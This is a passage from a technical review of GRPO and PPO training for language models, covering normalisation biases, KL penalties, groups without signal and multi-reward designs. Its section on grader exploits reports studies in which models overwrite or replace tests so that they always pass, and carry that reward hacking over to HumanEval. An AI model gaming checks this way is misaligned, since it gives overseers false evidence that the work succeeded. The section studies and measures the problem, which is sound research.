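*RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives the same account of the bias. It also compares two versions of a supervised method and finds longer outputs when training includes wrong responses as well as correct ones. The bias also occurs in implementations of PPO. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source ones and found that all of them divided by response length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every text has the same length, so the division is harmless.

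Dr. GRPO instead divides by a constant, such as the maximum response length. DAPO divides by the number of tokens in the whole group, so that every token in the group counts equally, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) does the same.

To test Dr. GRPO, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with each method. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. Dr. GRPO prevented this and reached similar accuracy, and its wrong responses were considerably shorter. Dr. GRPO changes both divisions, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of either, though the shorter responses are what one would expect from changing the length division.

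Their result casts doubt on the popular view that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer in training because the model was learning to reflect. Liu and colleagues compared R1-Zero with its base model and found that the average wrong response had grown from 1,039 to 8,206 characters, which fits the bias. But the average correct response had also grown about eightfold, from 621 to 4,965 characters, and the bias alone would have shortened correct responses. Longer reasoning may well have helped the model, or the tendency to write more may have spread from wrong responses to correct ones.

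The length bias does not seem to explain every difference between training on correct responses and training on wrong ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared the two and found the same performance trends with GRPO as with Liu and colleagues' corrected version.

### The case for dividing by the standard deviation

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by the standard deviation as an adaptive step size. Gradient methods can safely take longer steps where a function curves less. Ge and colleagues prove, for a simplified policy, that the curvature of a prompt's success rate p is at most a constant times p(1 − p), the variance of its reward. Very easy and very hard prompts therefore have low curvature, and the division gives them longer steps.

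They also prove a better bound on convergence speed with the division than without it, provided that the standard deviation averages less than 0.4 over prompts and training steps. A prompt's standard deviation is below 0.4 when its success rate is below 0.2 or above 0.8. The proof assumes exact gradients, prompts that do not interfere with each other, and only one correct response per prompt. The last assumption rules out competition between solutions such as A and B.

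In their experiments, the division helped when prompts differed in difficulty. On grade-school problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training with the division was ahead by about 3 percentage points on easy prompts and 7 on hard ones after 300 steps, though the gap later narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, it made no clear difference over three runs. The division also helped in Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 independent prompts, where the hardest quarter reached a success rate of 0.99 with it and 0.88 without. Some of that gap may come from larger steps overall, since the standard deviation of 0/1 rewards never exceeds 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles every advantage.

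This defence does not refute the charge of difficulty bias. With only one prompt, the division would change just the length of the step, but with many prompts that share the model's parameters, it also changes the direction of the combined update. Ge and colleagues' own variant, IS-GRPO, separates the two effects. It keeps the division but selects prompts with a probability proportional to the standard deviation of their rewards. Prompts that get longer steps are then selected less often, so the two factors cancel and the average update points along the gradient of the mean success rate. In the run where the division made no clear difference, IS-GRPO had a small lead. The benefit of adapting the steps therefore does not seem to depend on the difficulty bias.

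### GRPO's KL penalty

PPO puts its KL penalty, β times the log-ratio log [π(y_t)/π_ref(y_t)], into the reward. GRPO instead subtracts a KL estimate directly from the objective. For each token the estimate is

ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ = π_ref(y_t) / π(y_t).

If the policy gives a token a probability of 20% and the reference model gives it 10%, then ρ = 0.5 and GRPO's estimate is 0.19. If the policy gives it 5% instead, ρ = 2 and the estimate is 0.31. PPO's log-ratios for these two cases are 0.69 and −0.69. Both average to the KL divergence, but GRPO's estimate is never negative and is usually less noisy.

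Their gradients differ, however. Changing the policy affects the KL divergence by changing both each token's estimate and how often each token comes up. Differentiating GRPO's objective captures only the change in the estimates. Shah and colleagues show that the result is, token by token, the gradient of the forward KL divergence, Σ π_ref log (π_ref/π), which averages over tokens drawn from the reference model instead of the policy.

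The difference affects where training would come to rest. Suppose that each response is a single choice whose probability training can adjust freely, that groups are large, and that there is no division by length. GRPO's average update with the penalty is then

Σ [π(y) A(y) + β π_ref(y)] ∇log π(y).

With freely adjustable probabilities, this sum is zero only if the bracket is proportional to π(y). The brackets add up to β, because the advantages average zero and the reference probabilities add up to 1. So the bracket must equal β π(y), which gives

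π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − A(y)/β).

The policy that maximises PPO's objective, J − β KL, is proportional to π_ref(y) e^(R(y)/β). Like GRPO's formula, this multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so if training reached either optimum, solutions A and B would keep their ratio of four to one. The two policies differ in how often they are wrong. Starting from a success rate of 0.5 with β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO's policy would still be wrong about once in 2,500 responses, and PPO's about once in 70 billion. Real models adjust token probabilities through shared parameters, so these figures are not predictions, but they show that the forward penalty protects improbable responses much more strongly.

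This protection did not produce better models in Shah and colleagues' experiments. They trained two models on mathematics with leave-one-out advantages and compared the two placements of the penalty. Training was stable with GRPO's placement, but the models scored higher with PPO's. With β = 0.05, the relative improvement from using PPO's placement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen2.5-7B, and 16% and 4% for a Llama model. Liu and colleagues would drop the penalty. They argue that it was there to keep the policy where a learned reward model is accurate, which is unnecessary when a verifier checks the answer by rule.

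### In what sense GRPO maximises reward

For a single prompt, GRPO's average first step on a batch is a positive multiple of the gradient of expected reward, whatever the group size, provided there is no division by length and no KL penalty, so in that sense it maximises reward. For a set of prompts, it maximises the average of an increasing function of each prompt's success rate. Davis and Recht point out that, for any such function, the optimum for a sufficiently flexible model is a success rate of 1 on every prompt.

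The choice of function matters when the model cannot improve on every prompt at once. Suppose an update would raise the success rate on one prompt from 0.50 to 0.52 and lower it on another from 0.05 to 0.04. The mean success rate would rise by half a percentage point. But 2 arcsin √p would rise by 0.040 on the first prompt and fall by 0.048 on the second, so GRPO with very large groups would discourage the update. With groups of eight, the weights on the two prompts are closer together, and GRPO would favour the update.

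Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to the plain success rate. They compare the choice to choosing between two standard loss functions in classification, where the better one depends on the task. Dividing by length is harder to reconcile with the label "reward-maximising", because it can favour a change that leaves every success rate unchanged.

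## Rare successes and groups without signal

GRPO can learn only from mixed groups, which contain both correct and wrong responses. Bay and Yearick call all other groups silent. On a very hard prompt, most groups are silent, and most of the mixed ones contain only one correct response.

### How often groups are silent

If each response is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then all G are correct with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a silent group is the sum,

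p^G + (1 − p)^G.

| Success rate | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 53% |

The formula is symmetrical, so a success rate of 0.95 gives the same figures as 0.05. The average success rate of a training set is a poor predictor of how many groups are silent. If half the prompts have a success rate of 0.02 and the other half 0.98, the average is 0.5, but 85% of groups of eight are silent.

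Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the solve rates of Llama-3.1-8B on Big-Math. They found that 44% of groups of eight would be silent, and 17% of groups of 64. These figures include prompts that are too easy as well as too hard, and they come from recorded attempts, not a training run. Bay and Yearick also count 11.2% of the problems as silent at any group size, because the model solved either none or all of its 64 attempts. That claim is too strong, since a model with a success rate of 0.01 on a problem fails 64 times in a row more than half the time.

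Actual training runs show similar or higher rates. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained six Qwen2.5 models on mathematics with groups of eight and found that 28% to 45% of groups gave no signal. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) describes a run in which 55% of 800 groups contained only wrong answers and another 14.5% only correct ones. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) reports that 74% of groups gave no signal on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks.

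### What silent groups cost

*Beyond Variance* (2026) argues that silent groups can be frequent without being harmful, because they only skip an update. This is partly right. If advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, the average update over all groups, including silent ones, still follows the gradient of the success rate, so silent groups do not bias the direction of training. But they waste the compute used to generate their responses, and they leave fewer groups contributing to each batch's gradient, which makes it noisier.

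With the division, small groups also give hard prompts less weight than the arcsine objective implies. Bay and Yearick measure the shortfall in their one-parameter model, where the average update in very large groups is √(p(1 − p)). A group of size G achieves a fraction of this that is roughly

1 − 1 / (8Gp(1 − p)).

The exact number of responses needed to reach 95% is 11 at a success rate of 0.5 and 69 at 0.05. The approximation gives 10 and 53, and is too low for the hard prompt because it ignores groups without signal. A group of eight reaches 93% at a success rate of 0.5 but only 54% at 0.05.

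This group-size law describes how closely a group approximates one objective. It does not imply that larger groups reduce the number of responses needed to find rare successes. At a success rate of 0.01, a trainer needs about 103 responses on average to get one mixed group of eight, and about 135 for one of 64.

A group without signal can still change the model if the objective includes a KL penalty, as *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that on hard prompts, where the penalty is often the only active term, it can make the policy drift or even unlearn. The only relevant experiment among these works suggests that the penalty can help. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained small models to produce exact sequences, with a reward only at the end. On one task with sequences of length seven, GRPO's error was 14.5% with the penalty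 and 66.6% without it.

### A single success

In a group of G responses, a lone correct response has an advantage of √(G − 1), which grows from 2.6 for eight responses to 7.9 for 64. At a success rate of 0.05, 83% of the groups of eight that contain both correct and incorrect responses have exactly one correct response. At a success rate of 0.01, the share is about 96%. On very hard prompts, GRPO therefore learns almost entirely from single correct responses, each with the largest advantage the group size allows.

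This makes training sensitive to luck and to grading errors. If the model cannot solve a prompt but the verifier wrongly accepts 1% of its responses, about 8% of groups of eight will contain an accepted response, and GRPO will apply an advantage of about +2.6 to every token of that response. A response that guesses the right number after faulty reasoning gets the same advantage if it is the only one accepted. On a very easy prompt, if the verifier rejects one of eight correct responses, that response gets an advantage of about −2.6.

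GRPO gives a correct response a larger advantage when success on the prompt is rarer, regardless of which solution produced it, so it does not favour rare solutions as such. Suppose a group of eight responses to the seating problem has three correct responses by solution A, one by solution B and four wrong ones. All four correct responses get an advantage of +1.00. If B's response were the only correct one, it would get +2.65. If six responses by A were correct as well as B's, B's would get +0.38. The advantage of a response by B therefore shrinks as the model gets better at A, and a group with no response by B does not directly reinforce B.

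### What happens to the wrong responses

In a group with one success and seven failures, GRPO also lowers the probability of the seven wrong responses. Most of the probability they lose goes to other wrong responses. If a model could adjust the probability of each response freely, lowering the score of one would spread its lost probability over all the others in proportion to their current probabilities. On a prompt with a success rate of 0.01, correct responses would receive only about 1% of it, and wrong responses that were not in the group would receive nearly all the rest. Most of the increase in the success rate therefore has to come from raising the probability of the one correct response.

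In the paper on *ANCORA*, a system that writes and solves its own program-verification problems, Yang (2026) suggests that this can destabilise training when valid outputs are a tiny share of all possible texts. Yang proposes a plausible but unproven mechanism: the update depends on a few sampled failures, and the optimiser's momentum carries its noise through later groups that give no signal. Yang cites a related case, the theorem-proving model Kimina-Prover, whose output format broke down early in GRPO training. Its developers responded by randomly discarding some responses with negative advantages.

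Correct responses can lose probability too. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) sampled eight responses per question from three small models and kept only the mixed groups. For each question, they took one GRPO step from the original model and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct responses. It fell for some questions and hardly rose for many others, which they call lazy likelihood displacement. When they removed the negative advantages, the log-probability of the correct responses usually rose much more.

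The contrast formula for the update explains how this can happen. Recall that s̄₊ and s̄₋ are the average score vectors of the correct and wrong responses, and that the update is σ(s̄₊ − s̄₋). After a small step in this direction, the average log-probability of the group's correct responses changes in proportion to

σ (|s̄₊|² − s̄₊ · s̄₋).

It falls if s̄₊ · s̄₋ is larger than |s̄₊|², which requires s̄₋ to be longer than s̄₊ and to point in a similar direction. This cannot happen in a very large group, because s̄₊ approaches ∇p/p and s̄₋ approaches −∇p/(1 − p), which point in opposite directions. For small steps, displacement therefore results from using small groups.

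The cases Deng and colleagues examined fit this account. Correct responses gained least when the wrong ones were nearly correct or had the right answer in the wrong format. In one example, the model had to count the odd primes below 30. The wrong response listed the primes correctly but ended its list of odd numbers at 27, so its count left out 29. GRPO penalised every token in that response equally, including those in the correct list of primes.

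Dropping the penalties lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's average over five mathematics benchmarks from 41.1% to 39.8%. Reducing the penalty only on the tokens that did most harm to the correct responses instead raised the average to 41.9%, and improved a 3-billion-parameter model's average from 33.9% to 36.3%.

Displacement seems to be more serious in models that use tools. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied models that answer questions with a search engine. Late in training, about 60% of wrong responses began with a search that found the same documents as a correct response, so GRPO was penalising good searches. The log-probability of correct responses began to fall around step 60, while the reward was still rising. After step 120 the log-probability fell sharply, the gradients exploded and training collapsed.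 The early decline need not have been harmful in itself, since a model can succeed just as often while spreading probability over more varied correct responses. But adding a penalty whenever the likelihood of one of the model's searches or answers fell prevented the collapse and improved average results by 45% and 37% relative to plain GRPO on two model sizes.

### PPO's value model on hard prompts

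PPO does not compare responses within a group, so it can still learn when they all get the same reward. With γ and λ at 1, a wrong response gets an advantage of −V, where V is the value model's predicted chance of success. A batch of only wrong responses therefore still produces an update unless V is zero.

However, this update contributes little to learning. Suppose V is the same for every token of a response. The sum of π(y) ∇log π(y) over correct responses is ∇p, where p is the success rate, and over wrong ones it is −∇p, because the two sums must cancel. Correct responses therefore contribute (1 − V) ∇p to the average gradient and wrong ones contribute V ∇p. If the value model is accurate and the success rate is 0.05, only 5% of the average gradient comes from wrong responses, so PPO still learns little until it samples a correct one.

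A value model that is too optimistic gives wrong responses more weight. If it predicts 0.5 on the same prompt, each wrong response gets an advantage of −0.5, and there are 19 for every correct one. The average gradient stays the same, but individual estimates of it become noisier. A correct response gets an advantage below 1, because PPO does not divide by the spread of rewards for that prompt.

There is little direct evidence on how well PPO works on prompts that the model almost never solves. In the sequence task of *Target Policy Optimization*, PPO's error on sequences of length seven was 12.0%, close to GRPO's, and both methods got much worse as the sequences grew longer. Deng and colleagues note that PPO has been comparatively stable in the kind of search training where GRPO collapses. But *VRPO* (2025) shows an example of a wrong answer in which PPO's value model led to high advantages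 for both relevant and irrelevant passages.

*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces GRPO's group and PPO's large value model with a running estimate of expected reward, which serves as the baseline. The paper reports consistently better results than GRPO on complex reasoning tasks.

### Replacing silent groups

The best-known remedy is dynamic sampling, from *DAPO*. The trainer discards every group whose responses are all correct or all wrong and samples more prompts until mixed groups fill the batch. *DAPO* added this after its other changes, and the AIME 2024 score rose from 42 to 50. The paper reports that total training time hardly changed, because the longest responses largely determine how long a batch takes to generate, and the model needed fewer steps.

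Dynamic sampling gives each step more signal, but it doesn't help the hardest prompts in particular. Silent groups contribute nothing to the average update apart from any KL penalty, so replacing them with mixed groups from the same pool of prompts makes that update larger without changing its direction. A trainer could instead resample the same prompt until it gets a mixed group, but *Prism-GRPO* (2026) proves that the amount of sampling this takes grows without limit as the success rate approaches 0 or 1.

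### Learning from silent groups

He and colleagues propose monitoring the share of silent groups in each batch, which they call the advantage collapse rate. Across 245 combinations of model size, problem difficulty and group size, the average rate over the first 100 steps accounted for 62% of the variance in final accuracy. The rate is therefore a useful early warning, but this correlation does not show that silent groups cause poor results, because small models on hard problems would have many silent groups and low final scores in any case.

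Their remedy, AVSPO, adds invented rewards when it computes the mean and standard deviation for a group whose real rewards are all equal. With one invented reward in a group of eight, each response gets an advantage of −0.35 if all are wrong and +0.35 if all are correct. For a single prompt, the resulting update points in the right direction on average, for the same reason that PPO can learn from wrong responses, but AVSPO changes how much weight different prompts get.

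AVSPO reduced the share of silent groups to between 11% and 18% and raised average accuracy by about 4 to 6 points over GRPO. On the MATH benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 65.0% accuracy with GRPO, 68.3% with dynamic sampling, which required 1.8 times as much sampling, and 74.1% with AVSPO. Dropping the silent groups was enough to raise GRPO's result to 67.1%, perhaps because averaging over fewer groups makes the steps larger. However, the GRPO baseline was weak. GRPO lowered the same model's accuracy on grade-school problems from 86.3% to 65.3%, and accuracy was still only 69.7% with AVSPO.

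Neither method distinguishes a near miss from a hopeless attempt. *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (SGPO; Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a second language model as a judge, which compares each wrong response with a reference solution and finds the first faulty step. If that is the fourth of five steps, the response scores 3/5, which SGPO converts into a partial reward. Responses in an all-wrong group then usually have different rewards, and those that stayed correct longest get positive advantages.

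Chen and colleagues applied this to all-wrong groups during the first three of twelve passes through the training data, which added at most an estimated 2.5% more time. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the average over nine benchmarks was 63.7% with GRPO and between 64.9% and 66.2% with SGPO, depending on the judge. Other models gained about one point or less. The gains were uneven, and on AIME 2025 the 7-billion-parameter model scored lower than before training with every judge. With 16 attempts per problem on five competitions and exams, SGPO solved ten problems that GRPO missed, and the reverse happened once. These results suggest that all-wrong groups contain information about problems at the edge of the model's ability.

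Yang advises against giving failed responses any partial reward. In early runs of *ANCORA*, partial rewards for features such as closed code blocks repeatedly made the final results worse, although he did not test this in a controlled comparison. A program can have such features and still be far from correct, so rewarding them may lead the model away from working programs. SGPO's judge checks responses against a reference solution, which makes its partial rewards more trustworthy, but they still raise the probability of responses with wrong final answers.

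## Graded rewards and several rewards added together

Graded rewards include the partial credit from SGPO's judge, a reward model's score, and a sum of points for correctness, format and length. With a reliable 0/1 verifier, two responses get different rewards only when one is correct and the other is wrong. With graded rewards, the difference may also come from noise in the grader or from the scale the designer chose for one component. PPO and GRPO respond to the difference in the same way whatever its source.

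### Near-ties

Suppose a judge gives seven responses a score of 0.70 and an eighth 0.71. The mean is 0.70125 and the standard deviation is 0.0033, so GRPO's advantages are −0.38 for the seven and +2.65 for the eighth. Seven wrong responses and one correct one would get the same advantages, because multiplying all the rewards in a group by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the advantages.

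If the judge might have ranked the responses differently on a second reading, that +2.65 is mostly chance. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models a reward as true quality plus noise, and the two variances add. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 and true quality has a standard deviation of 0.1 within a group, noise makes up 1% of the reward variance. If the standard deviation of true quality is only 0.001, noise makes up 99%. Dividing by the group's standard deviation scales quality and noise alike, so these percentages stay the same, but it gives the second group as much weight as the first. Without the division, the second group's advantages would be about a tenth as large as the first's. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related bound in which, for a given amount of grader noise, a prompt with a hundredth of the reward variance has a noise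 floor 100 times as high.

In the experiment on quality and diversity, a Llama model learned from a reward model's scores on open-ended requests. Dropping the division raised its length-corrected win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark from 48.7% to 52.6%. In mathematics with 0/1 rewards, the division made little difference.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, explain why 0/1 rewards are safer than graded ones. In a mixed group of eight, the standard deviation of 0/1 rewards always lies between 0.33 and 0.50, so dividing by it can change the relative weight of two groups by a factor of at most 1.51. Graded rewards have no such limit. They train models to recommend films for requests that several people have already answered. Their own method gives a title a reward of 1 if any respondent named it, but they also tested a graded reward equal to the share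 of respondents who named it. Under the graded reward, if only one of eight lists contains a title that one respondent in 40 named, that list gets the same advantage as if all 40 had named it. Li, Jiang and colleagues regard this 40-fold amplification as a worst case. A Llama model trained with the graded reward diverged after about 850 steps, while a Qwen model with an added control on list length trained normally.

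*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) shows that an extreme reward has the opposite effect on the rest of its group. Suppose four wrong responses earn 0, three correct ones earn 1, and a bug gives an eighth response 100. The eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, while the correct ones get −0.36 and the wrong ones −0.39, so GRPO penalises correct responses almost as much as wrong ones.

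### Failed responses with positive advantages

Some graders use a few ordered grades, with negative values for failure. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge which of two answers to a problem was correct. A correct judgement earned 1 or 0.5, depending on the model's confidence, and a failed one earned −1 or −2. In one example, a failed response earned −1 in a group with a mean of −1.125, which seven responses at −1 and one at −2 would produce. Its advantage was therefore +0.125 before any division, and GRPO made it more probable. In one early training batch, 18% of responses were failures with positive advantages.

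Their remedy, CoRPO, sets the baseline to the group mean or a correctness threshold, here 0, whichever is higher. The response in the example then gets an advantage of −1, and no failed response can get a positive advantage.

On a prompt where the group mean is always below the threshold, CoRPO's baseline is constant, so it does not change the average policy gradient. Pushing responses at −2 down twice as hard as those at −1 still makes the −1 responses more common relative to the −2 responses. This follows from the reward, which is higher for a mild failure than for a severe one. A PPO value model that predicted −1.125 would give responses at −1 the same positive advantage. If a designer does not want to encourage mild failures, the direct solution is to give all failures the same reward.

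The measured benefit of CoRPO is small. The model trained to judge code averaged 65.5% on new coding problems with CoRPO and 67.1% with GRPO. On mathematics, which it had not trained on, it averaged 61.7% with CoRPO and 60.2% with GRPO. For the model trained on mathematics, CoRPO scored 1.5 points lower than GRPO on mathematics and 0.2 points higher on code.

### Adding rewards on different scales

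Developers often add several rewards together and run GRPO on the total. Suppose two independent rewards have standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.05 within a group. The first accounts for 99% of the variance of the total, and its typical contribution to an advantage is ten times that of the second. It therefore determines nearly all of the update, even if the developers consider the second more important.

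*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) states this as a theorem. If the reward components are independent and the group is large, the correlation between a component and the advantage is the component's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. In the example, the correlations are 0.995 and 0.10. The theorem also holds for Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, because the imbalance arises when the rewards are added.

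They trained models to translate from English, using one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more. A Llama model trained with GRPO to translate into Japanese learned to write plain English instead. Its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In translation into Chinese, the share of outputs in a language other than Chinese rose from 14.7% before training to 68.7% with GRPO and 70.7% with Dr. GRPO.

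A small component can also dominate the differences in reward within a group when the large one is constant. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) studied agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Agents received 10 points for success and a second reward for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. The second reward had a coefficient of 0.1, which limited its total to 0.1 points per episode. When every attempt in a group fails, the success reward is the same for all of them. If the prediction reward then accounts for most of the remaining variation, dividing by the standard deviation cancels its coefficient.

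The agents learned to seek situations that they could predict almost perfectly, and stopped completing tasks. With coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the final success rate never exceeded 1%. Removing only the division brought the success rate back to its level in training without the prediction reward. The software had normalised over individual steps, up to about 200 per group, which allowed much larger advantages than normalising over four whole attempts would. The size of the effect may therefore differ in other implementations, but the coefficient still cancels.

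### Normalising each reward separately

Adding rewards can also hide how they differ. In a group of two, any two unequal totals give advantages of −1 and +1. With two 0/1 rewards, GRPO therefore treats totals of 0 and 1, where one response is better on one reward, exactly like totals of 0 and 2, where it is better on both. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose the following order of steps:

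1. Normalise each reward separately within the group.
2. Add the normalised rewards for each response.
3. Normalise the sums over the whole batch.

After the second step, totals of 0 and 1 become −1 and +1, while totals of 0 and 2 become −2 and +2. The third step rescales all groups together, so it keeps the ratio between these values. MO-GRPO uses the first two steps. If the K rewards are uncorrelated, each reward then has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, whatever its original scale.

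Normalising each reward separately cannot recover every difference between responses. Liu, Dong and colleagues give the example of three responses with rewards of 1, 1 and 0 on one component and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Each response's total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. Liu, Dong and colleagues state that GDPO's advantages would not be zero, but the two sets of normalised rewards are opposites, so with equal weights they also add up to zero.

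In the Chinese experiment, 68.7% of outputs were in the wrong language with GRPO and 5.6% with MO-GRPO. Adding a large penalty for writing in another language also worked, reducing the share to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO. In the Japanese experiment, Ichihara and colleagues estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, before training. Using these fixed values prevented the problem almost as well as MO-GRPO did. This suggests that the rewards need comparable scales but need not be normalised again for each group.

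Liu, Dong and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on several tasks. The results for GRPO and GDPO below are averages of five runs for tool calling and of 16 samples per problem for mathematics:

| Task and model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 1.5B | accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
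| | over 4,000 tokens | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1 7B | accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | over 4,000 tokens | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

On AIME, GDPO drastically shortened responses while losing less accuracy than GRPO did. On easier mathematics benchmarks, the two methods were often within a point of each other, and GRPO was sometimes ahead.

Removing the division from GRPO is a simpler way to distinguish totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2, but in the tool-calling task it produced the correct format 0% of the time. A plausible explanation is that correctness ranged from −3 to 3 and format only from 0 to 1. The division enlarges differences in format when responses are about equally correct, and without it these differences stay small.

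### What separate normalisation costs

Normalising each reward separately discards its scale, which the designer may have intended. Suppose correctness is worth 1 point and format 0.1, and in a group of eight the only correct response is also the only badly formatted one. The totals are 1 for that response and 0.1 for the others, so GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65. With separate normalisation, it gets +2.65 for correctness and −2.65 for format. The two advantages cancel, as they do for the other seven responses, so the model learns nothing from the group.

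Designers can restore priorities by weighting the rewards after normalisation. A weight of 0.1 on format would give the correct response +2.38. Weights are less reliable when one reward is much easier to earn than another. In the mathematics experiments, models learned to stay under the length limit within about 100 steps, and accuracy fell at first. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only to correct responses worked better. It raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong responses also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

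*What Broke & Why* recommends the same kind of rule after four unsuccessful runs with separate normalisation. It attributes two of the failures to a diluted correctness signal. One of the other runs ran out of memory, so the four runs are weak evidence about the method in general. *RVPO* (2026) also objects that an average of normalised rewards still allows a high score on one component to compensate for violating another, so normalisation cannot make a requirement binding.

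### Exploits of the grader

Even with a single, noise-free 0/1 reward, training can strengthen behaviour that exploits a flaw in the reward. Suppose a model tries to solve a hard programming problem in 90% of its responses and succeeds in 10% of those. In the remaining responses it overwrites the tests and always passes. The verifier therefore accepts 19% of all responses. Before any division, an accepted response has an advantage of +0.81 and a rejected one −0.19, so honest attempts average −0.09 and exploits +0.81. Training therefore shifts probability from honest attempts to the exploit, although each correct solution gets the same advantage as each exploit. PPO with an accurate value model would do the same.

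*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) measured this under GRPO, in a case where the exploit was reliably rewarded and already more common than correct solutions at the start. Before training, the verifier accepted 69.5% of test responses but only 30.5% were correct. After 320 training responses, it accepted 99.4% and only 2.2% were correct. All five runs showed the same changes.

Reliability seems to matter even for an exploit that the model tries from the beginning. In a coding experiment in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models first tried to rewrite the test assertions, but failed. After about ten steps they returned to honest solutions, which rarely worked on the harder problems. From around step 25 they replaced the tests with print statements that always passed, and this remained their main approach for the rest of training.

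Such habits can spread beyond the training task. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models in an environment where they could tamper with the verifier, then tested them on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had a reward hacking rate of 4% on HumanEval, which rose to 41% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B's rate was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. On HumanEval the models wrote code tailored to the visible tests, a different exploit from the one they had used in training.

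### How easily an advantage changes sign

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) assume that much reward hacking comes from advantages with the wrong sign, which make bad responses more probable. They ask how much a reward model would have to change to flip the sign of a given advantage.

A typical reward model turns a response into a list of numbers, h, and computes the reward as a weighted sum of them. Write w for the weights and h̄ for the group's average of h. Without division, the advantage of response j is w · (h_j − h̄). The smallest change in w that can bring it to zero has length

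Δ_j = |A_j| / |h_j − h̄|.

An advantage's sign is fragile if the advantage is small even though the response differs greatly from the others. The method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j, where ε is the size of the error in w that it guards against. With ε = 0.1, an advantage with Δ_j = 0.2 is halved and one with Δ_j = 0.05 is reversed. GRPO's division does almost the opposite to near-ties, turning small reward differences between dissimilar responses into large advantages.

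To test the method, Ono and colleagues trained models with a small reward model and evaluated them with a stronger one. With Dr. GRPO, the share of wrong signs grew during training. On a summarisation task, summaries from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat human-written ones 21.0% of the time after Dr. GRPO and 60.0% after SignCert-PO. SignCert-PO had no such advantage with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 66.9% after Dr. GRPO, 66.0% after SignCert-PO and 78.3% after BSPO, a rival method. Ono and colleagues chose the settings for all methods using the stronger reward model, which would not be available in practice. Both Dr. GRPO and SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty, since they collapsed when it was very small.

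SignCert-PO suits an uncertain reward model but protects less against one that is confidently wrong. If the reward model scores an exploit much higher than similar honest responses, Δ is large and the method leaves the advantage almost unchanged.

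## Does the objective itself prefer the frequent solution?

With a reliable 0/1 verifier, solutions A and B of the seating problem earn the same reward, so if training makes A more likely and B less likely, something other than the reward must be the cause. Researchers have claimed that expected reward is the same however a policy splits its correct answers between A and B, that a KL penalty makes the optimal policy keep the starting model's ratio of A to B, and that maximising expected reward inevitably leads to a single solution. The first two claims are about which policies are optimal and the third is about how the policy changes during training, so they conflict less than they seem to.

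### Indifference among correct solutions

The argument for indifference rests on the premises that the verifier gives every correct response the same reward and that expected reward is linear in the probabilities. In the seating problem, expected reward is π(A) + π(B), so moving ten percentage points of probability from B to A leaves it unchanged.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) states as a theorem that every policy that produces only correct responses maximises expected reward, so the objective does not favour any of these policies over the others. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) makes the same point and describes the objective as completely flat over these policies. The result also applies to GRPO's implied objective, 2 arcsin √p, because it too depends only on the success rate p.

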